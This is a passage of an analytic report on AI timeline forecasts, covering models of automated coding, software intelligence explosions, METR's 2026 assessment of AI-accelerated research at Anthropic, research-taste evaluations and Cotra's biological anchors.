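|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's inputs | 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| Higher requirement for AC | 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| Lower uplift now | 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| Slower doubling | 2 | 10 months | 20 | Early 2030 |
| Lower uplift and slower doubling | 1.2 | 10 months | 20 | Early 2032 |

The doubling time matters most because it multiplies the whole result, while the other inputs affect only the number of doublings. The requirement for AC is hard to estimate because nobody has seen an automated coder, but it matters least. The present uplift matters a great deal if it is close to 1. At 1.04, AC would be almost nine doublings away and would arrive in spring 2030, even with Kokotajlo's doubling time.

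A figure that low has some support. A METR study found uplifts of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees gave a much higher average estimate of 4 in an April 2026 survey, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because the survey followed an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

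The most influential input is the doubling time of uplift minus 1, and its accuracy depends largely on how consistently one company's employees estimate their own uplift. They probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the doubling time is still correct. But enthusiasm for new coding agents could make the exaggeration grow, and the measured doubling time would then be too short.

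The full model lets the doubling time change. AI's help with research speeds up later progress, and AI eventually learns to do every coding task, so uplift rises faster as AC approaches. The group also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue to the level it might reach at AC. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group admits it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its views.

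After making their own adjustments, the three forecasters gave these dates for AC in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters use the same model and nearly agree on the earliest plausible date, but their latest plausible dates are 40 years apart. Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he cut its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60% to allow for factors it might omit.

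### From faster coding to faster research

Researchers also read, plan, discuss and interpret results, so doubling their coding speed doesn't double their research. METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, to convert one into the other:

research output = (code produced)^s × (other work produced)^(1−s)

Suppose researchers spend 40% of their working time on coding. If AI doubles the amount of code while other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3. A twentyfold increase in code, Kokotajlo's requirement for AC, raises it by a factor of only 3.3.

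Even this estimate may be too high, because under the formula a company can make up for a lack of ideas with ever more code. If every project instead needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, cutting coding time to zero would make research only 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would remain. METR therefore also considers a more general formula in which one kind of work is a poorer substitute for the other.

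An automated coder would thus be a smaller turning point than its name suggests, unless AI were also good at the rest of AI research. Research taste is part of that remaining work, so it matters that early results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in taste on some tasks. After seeing these results, Lifland assumed that AI's taste would improve slightly faster.

### When the feedback loop speeds up

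Suppose AI eventually does all the research. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on two opposing effects, which a standard equation from the economics of growth describes:

g = c·L^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips, and g is the growth rate of A. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

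Now hold the number of chips fixed. When software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research, so L rises in proportion to A. Writing L = kA, where k is another constant, gives

g = c·(kA)^λ·A^(−β) = c·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, the growth rate falls, and if r equals 1, software improves at a constant exponential rate.

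Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double AI's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

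If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into eight months. Real software has limits, so growth would not actually be infinite. Eth and Davidson call this kind of feedback loop a *software intelligence explosion* when it accelerates with a fixed number of chips.

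Progress could still be very fast even if the loop slows down. If the first doubling took a month and r was 0.7, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, ignoring any losses from working in parallel. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this might be similar to how much leading AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, including gains from extra chips. A conservative forecaster who shows that r is below 1 has therefore ruled out runaway growth, but not a year of very fast progress when AI can already do everything its developers can.

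### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r from human work by comparing the growth of research effort with the improvement in software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* did this for several kinds of software, and Eth and Davidson list the central estimates:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
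| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

For comparison, Epoch cites an estimate of about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole. Research seems to yield unusually high returns in software, but the estimates are imprecise. The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4, and none of the software estimates is clearly above or below 1.

Epoch trusts the chess figure most because the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record how much each change improves the program and how many tests they run. In the other fields, Epoch had only one average rate of improvement and had to measure effort by counting the people who published papers. That count misses some of the work because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision.

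Some of the estimates measure the wrong kind of progress for this purpose. The condition for acceleration is about how much research a set of chips can do, but the computer vision data measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a model needs. Researchers in every field also had more computing power each year, so the estimates may attribute to researchers some progress that came from better hardware.

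The equation comes from studies of economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years. It sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so under the equation an enormous workforce would make progress almost instantly, although real experiments take time to finish.

### Davidson's case for rapid acceleration

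Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has made the most detailed case that the loop would speed up. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine AI that replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They keep the number of chips fixed and ask how much faster software would improve.

Davidson and Houlden first estimate the immediate jump in the speed of AI progress. Their simple calculation assumes that labour and computing power matter equally and that work in parallel brings diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. Estimates from surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose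 a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easier improvements.

To find out what happens after the jump, they start from the 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, tools and other methods add to the gains from training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
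| Researchers can no longer find easy improvements on ever larger machines | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Their range for the final figure is 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. Overall, they put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%. They think *AI 2027* is towards the fast end of the possibilities, with only about a 20% chance that events would move faster than its writers' median.

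The final figure of 1.2 is fragile because it depends on the first adjustment, which doubles r. Davidson and Houlden based that adjustment on small machine learning experiments and on studies of how much productivity rises with ability. Without it, r would be 0.6 and the loop would slow down. Even with r at 1.2, progress would accelerate only mildly, since at their median settings each doubling would at first take about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the speed in their typical case therefore comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the returns only have to be good enough to stop progress slowing down too soon. The jump is the more robust part of their argument because it depends less on whether r is just above or just below 1.

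How far software can improve is even less certain. They guess it could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before it reaches its limits. Part of their reasoning is that the human brain learns from far less data than its size seems to allow, and that people spend little of their lives studying their profession. These are reasons to think software is not close to its limits, but they give little basis for estimating how far away those limits are.

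### Experiments need computing power

The most serious objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as thought, and automating the researchers would not supply more chips to run those experiments. Erdil made this point in his case for a late date. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because bigger machines let researchers test algorithms they couldn't test before. If so, software progress might slow sharply when the supply of chips stops growing.

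The growth equation can include this. Replace research labour with a mixture of labour and computing power for experiments, K:

research input = L^α × K^(1−α)

If computing power (K) stays fixed, the exponent on labour falls from λ to λα, so r falls in proportion to α. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated from AI companies' spending that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input, which leaves one-third for labour (α). For computer vision, r would then fall from 1.4 to about 0.5, well below the value the loop needs.

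The problem is worse if more labour is of little use without more computing power, and vice versa. Once automated researchers had planned the best use of every chip, adding more researchers would achieve almost nothing, and no value of r could sustain the explosion. In Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson accepts this as one of the strongest objections to his view.

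*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. It examines how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed as their relative cost changed. The basic model suggests that labour can replace computing power quite easily. A second model, which accounts for useful experiments becoming more expensive as the leading AI systems get larger, suggests the opposite. The same data can therefore support an intelligence explosion or rule one out, depending on whether researchers have to experiment at full scale.

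Eth and Davidson argue that experiments often don't need to be as large as the biggest models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them. Automated researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear and study every result in depth. They could also concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

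These replies are plausible for the first few years' worth of progress. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. But they were imagining a modest change to their own jobs. They have never shared a company's chips with thousands of AIs that work without rest, and some ideas do fail only at full scale.

The two sides differ less about the effect of fixed hardware than their conclusions suggest. Davidson and Houlden's two adjustments for it reduce r by almost 60%, from 4 to 1.7, while the Epoch calculation cuts r by two-thirds. Applying the larger cut to Davidson and Houlden's 4, and then making their last adjustment, would give about 0.9. The two sides disagree more about whether r should start as high as 4, which depends on how much extra research a more capable AI can do. Forecasters would learn more from experiments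 that gave researchers different amounts of computing power, or compared AI systems of different ability on the same research problem, than from another estimate based on old data.

### Training time and data

Training a leading AI system takes months. If each generation has to train the next from scratch, each round of improvement would take at least as long as training does. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. It could also improve tools and fine-tuning without retraining the model from scratch. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

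The AI Futures Project accepted part of this objection in August 2026. Its model had applied every software improvement immediately, but the revised version simulates the training run first. This change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead went further and required at least six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, because real research has more steps than a simplified model.

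Data could also run short, since past AI progress relied on rapidly growing amounts of it. Forethought replies in its newsletter that better software reduces both the data and the computing power needed to reach a given ability. An automated researcher could therefore work inside a data centre on learning from fewer examples, then use the result elsewhere. This reply is weaker if most apparent software progress has come from better data, an argument made on Patel's podcast. Lifland leaves data out of the model but moves his dates slightly later to allow for it.

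### The slowest step

Automating most of a job speeds it up less than people tend to expect, because the remaining human work takes up all the time. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly, and people still have to do the rest, then

speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. The last few per cent therefore have a large effect on speed, and they are likely to include the messy work that AI does worst. The limit that the remaining work sets on speed is weaker in the AI Futures Model, where strength in one coding task can make up slightly for weakness in another and AI is assumed to do all of them eventually.

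METR's simpler model, which Kwa built in about 15 hours, conservatively assumes that people must do every task AI can't and that AI never automates the whole job. It also leaves out research taste and faster-than-exponential growth, and it has 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Even so, its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032, and it projects research output 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035.

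The slowest step delays 99% automation of AI research less than one might expect because the other inputs keep growing. Kwa assumed that companies' human research labour would double every year until 2029 and that their computing power would grow 2.6 times a year. If growth in both slowed sharply around 2030 and researchers found no new way to improve AI, he thought 99% automation could slip beyond 2036. The date also depends heavily on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much better AI has to become to automate each further share of the work. Both would have to be unfavourable to delay 99% automation beyond 2036.

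This is good evidence that an early date doesn't require a runaway explosion. It is weaker evidence for 2032 itself, because Kwa based the inputs on educated guesses. He assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of AI research by January 2026, and he could not usefully test the model on earlier years because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

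## Evidence from 2026 that AI research has sped up

For most of 2026, outsiders could only guess how much AI was speeding up AI research, because companies published scattered figures about their own staff that nobody else could check. On November 5, METR published an assessment it had carried out inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the current speed-up. Five days later, the AI Futures Project forecast that the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

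### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's summary, they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

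METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR's main public evidence on the first question is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

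METR concluded from this and from evidence it could not publish that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Well-specified tasks are those that a computer program or a language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

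The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration under way in autumn 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025, so the 80% does not apply to the whole year.

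AI was still working mainly as an assistant. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". According to Chan and Huamani, METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. This counts somewhat against conservative forecasts that such shortages will stop the feedback loop early, but it shows only that they had not done so at a twofold speed-up.

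### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

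The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR wrote that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. A check of how Anthropic divided computing power between safety and capabilities was also planned, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

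The redactions weaken METR's 80% figure more than its finding of a doubling. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders have almost no way to check it. They can compare the doubling with the published AECI scores and with Epoch's own index. But forecasts of a feedback loop depend on the 80% figure at least as much as on the doubling.

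### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one of the two ways to reach it is with a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said its newest model did not seem close to doing this.

The other is a doubling of the overall pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. The baseline takes account of both the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues. METR's central estimates of a twofold pace and an 80% share for AI would fit the first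 two conditions.

Anthropic's account of how close it was to the threshold changed several times in 2026:

- In August, its public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which also read the private version, calculated from the figures there that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.
- On November 2, the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
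- On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The public and private August reports also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted material, thought, based on the public assessment, that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

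The November decision is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it either observes or *expects*, and the company said its decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models. Acting on expectations is sensible for safety, because benchmark results appear only after the research behind them is finished. But Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders have little new to test. Meeting the threshold leads to closer recording of AI development, more security research and more thorough alignment testing.

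### From a doubling to a 1.7-fold speed-up

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two estimates into one number. They calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. If separate causes of a speed-up multiply, then 80% of a doubling is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

and the remaining factor of about 1.15 comes from everything else.

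A 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress is a much larger claim than saying that AI makes researchers 1.7 times as productive. Cotra explains why by working backwards from overall progress. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the software, software has to improve by more than the overall factor. Let s be the share of normal progress that comes from software:

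overall speed-up = (1 − s) + s × software speed-up

With s at one half, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so faster researchers don't speed up software in proportion. If labour and computing power matter equally,

software speed-up = √(labour speed-up)

and labour has to speed up by 2.4², or about 5.8 times. Going the other way, researchers who worked 1.7 times as fast would improve software only 1.3 times as fast and raise the overall pace by a mere 15%.

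Applying the same reasoning to a full doubling, Cotra estimates that software has to improve two to three times as fast, which requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. She then raises this to roughly ten, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. She compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way.

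The calculation is sensitive to how much computing power matters. Epoch researchers put its share of the research input at two-thirds, which would change the square root to a cube root. Labour would then have to go about 14 times as fast to produce a 1.7-fold speed-up, more than even Anthropic's own staff report. If Epoch's estimate is right, either AI contributes less than METR thinks or the formula leaves out some other way AI helps, such as choosing better experiments.

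### Staff surveys and measured productivity

Surveys and controlled studies disagree so much that it is hard to tell how much AI speeds up human work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. Afterwards, they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR's next study, in February 2026, found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2.

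Anthropic's staff report much more. Their average estimate was a factor of 4 in April, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12 by November. She finds this surprisingly close to the tenfold speed-up she calculated.

The table shows what each estimate would imply for overall progress, with the equal weights used above and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

| Source of the estimate | Labour speed-up | Software speed-up | Overall speed-up |
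|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 study, upper figure | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Anthropic's April survey | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Needed for a 1.7-fold overall speed-up | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Informal staff reports, November | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The first two rows refer to coding, so the effect on all research work would be even smaller. The estimates range from a change too small to notice to one that more than doubles the pace, and averaging them would not show which is right.

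Part of the disagreement may reflect a real difference, because staff at Anthropic use newer models than METR's volunteers had, including unreleased ones, and work at a company organised around AI agents. But METR's 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. METR (2026) said in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that a survey of how staff used the company's model gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be.

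Counting code is a way to measure a speedup without relying on people's impressions of how fast they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In a post that gave his own opinion, METR's Thomas Kwa used figures of this kind to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers work. If programmers used to spend half their time writing code, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, then reducing the writing time to zero would only double their output. An eightfold increase suggests that the other work has sped up too, or that each piece of code now needs less of it.

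The eightfold figure could also mean that people are producing code they don't need. One reader replied that his team could now test more product ideas, but found good ones about as often as before. If so, each line of code is worth less, and the figure is weak evidence about research.

### Research taste under test

An automated researcher needs good judgment about experiments as well as fast coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgment by giving AI models and people eight unpublished, open-ended research problems like those at leading AI companies. Each participant designed an experiment, studied the result and decided what to try next. The same coding agent did all the programming, so a model couldn't score well merely by writing better code.

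They measured taste by how much computation a researcher needed to reach a given score. A researcher who matches an expert's score with half the computation, counted over experiments run one after another, has twice the expert's taste. Together, the 24 human experts made at least two attempts on every problem, and the best attempt on each set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, at about one-thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

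Opus 5.5 beat the best of several recruited experts. This is some of the best evidence for the aggressive view, because research taste was expected to lag behind coding. In runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's findings, AI's taste in September 2026 typically only equals that of a median researcher at a leading company.

But the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead over people could be slight. Jaffe and Sherburn also set the research problem in advance and scored the outcome. Deciding which problem is worth months of work is a large part of what the best researchers do, and AI did badly on the two tests that came closest to it, METR's on designing evaluations and Epoch's on its own research. So a company could get a lot of help from AI that is excellent at refining experiments and still need people to choose the questions.

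### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project changed its dates four times in less than a year, and each change in 2026 made them earlier. The first three rows below give median dates for the automated coder (AC). The last gives the forecast for SAR, a *later* milestone:

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 | A new model with slower progress before AC |
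| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027 | SAR probably in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In April, the AI Futures Project switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for recent models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AC would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

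In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made a smaller change, describing the group's dates as only slightly earlier and its evidence as noticeably better. It also estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in April.

The November change was much larger than it looks in the table. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland had not expected even AC until 2030, but within three months he thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Some news items in October 2026 wrongly gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's current date. His median for AGI had been December 2030 in January and had since moved earlier.

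Lifland and colleagues tried several methods before settling on their November forecast:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on software research | July or December 2027 |
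| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

They concluded from these that SAR would probably come in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, their standard for AGI, would arrive before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all concern the same short period and most draw on Anthropic's data or METR's assessment of it. One mistake there could move several dates together. The earliest date is the least secure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, so keeping only the runs that match means relying on less than 4% of them. If the model gave that speedup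 such a low probability because its structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match it for the wrong reasons.

The group noticed the problem. When it also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates became later. It tried to explain why the model failed but reached no firm conclusion. It also warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was more surprised by the forecasters than by METR. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, while Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people now treated superintelligence that year as the normal expectation. He pointed out that a small error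 in the rate of acceleration greatly changes the date.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

The late-2025 acceleration might have come from a new training method that Anthropic adopted later than its rivals. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents for that speed-up, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement underwent a similar doubling in late 2025 and looked roughly steady before and after. On this account, each company sped up once, at different times, and the second speed-up can be explained without a feedback loop.

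This explanation would also help account for METR's 1.4 figure. If OpenAI had already accelerated by 2024, including its models makes the earlier period look faster and the recent change smaller. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI influenced the start of the acceleration. The disagreement is over what has kept the pace high since then, and METR's evidence on that question is not public.

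Another possibility is that much of the gain came in one jump, when Anthropic released its larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could make this case. But METR's graph also includes unreleased models, and they continue to improve too quickly for a single jump to explain all of the gain. dprkay replotted the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the scores quite well. AI's contribution to a speed-up that size would be a factor nearer 1.5 than 1.7.

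The index could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic chooses the benchmarks in AECI, and if its training suits them unusually well, scores will rise faster than general ability. But nostalgebraist also found Anthropic's acceleration in Epoch's public index, so it isn't just a product of the company's own tests. Models now do so well on many of Anthropic's benchmarks that few questions are hard enough to distinguish the newest models.

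Well-specified tasks may be the wrong ones to measure. The short horizons that Naam calculated for real work at OpenAI and Google support this objection, but he had no comparable data from Anthropic, which could be ahead of both. He called hiding the most compelling evidence irresponsible for a company that expected AI to double its pace of progress.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in 2027 at about the pace of the past year. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, they should rise faster. Steady growth would be good evidence against a runaway loop, but it would not necessarily rule out an early date for SAR. Lifland and colleagues' extrapolation of research taste assumes no further acceleration and still reaches SAR by the end of 2027. A conservative forecaster who also rejects that date has to show that human researchers remain employed because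 of skills other than those measured so far.

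## How much computing power each pathway needs

Most forecasts of transformative AI in 2027 or soon after extrapolate from a few years when the leading companies multiplied their computing power every year. That growth can't last long, because it would soon take more chips, electricity and money than today's economy can supply. If AI doesn't become transformative before the growth slows, it could take decades longer.

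### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, set out the best-known method for turning computing power into a date. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system.
2. Project how much computation a developer could afford each year, given falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms.
3. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

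The first step is the hardest, because nobody has trained such a system. Cotra used reference points from biology, called *biological anchors*. For several of them, she started from the computation a human brain performs and estimated how much training a neural network of that size would need. The estimate depends on whether the network has to learn tasks that last seconds or years. The largest anchor is all the computation animal brains performed over the course of evolution. According to a guide by Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of the probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

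The method estimates the year when someone could afford the training run. Cotra told AXRP (2021) that she used this year as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive, and her median was about 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She had assumed that a transformative system would have to do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest.

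According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the report's biggest mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image-recognition networks, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, but efficiency roughly tripled every year. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the image test, where researchers had already made most of the possible gains.

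Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The report's gap was about twelve factors of ten, which takes about 22 years to close at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist used this as an example of how an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

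In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that included AI's help with research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's version, which gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten presents this as encouraging, since correcting one or two inputs produces a date close to what many forecasters now expect. But agreement with other forecasts doesn't test the anchors, and nobody will know whether the estimate of the required computation was about right until a system reaches that amount. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors from the start and expected some new method to make them irrelevant. No such method has appeared, but his conclusion that AI would probably arrive before 2050 looks better than Cotra's original median.

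The model was also overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that it used fixed values for the price of computing power and for algorithmic progress, although both were very uncertain. It gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the date that is now the typical median forecast.

### Fast growth before a slowdown

If transformative AI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, it is most likely to arrive in the years when effective compute grows fastest. Each tenfold increase is another chance to reach the required amount, and these increases take longer when growth slows.

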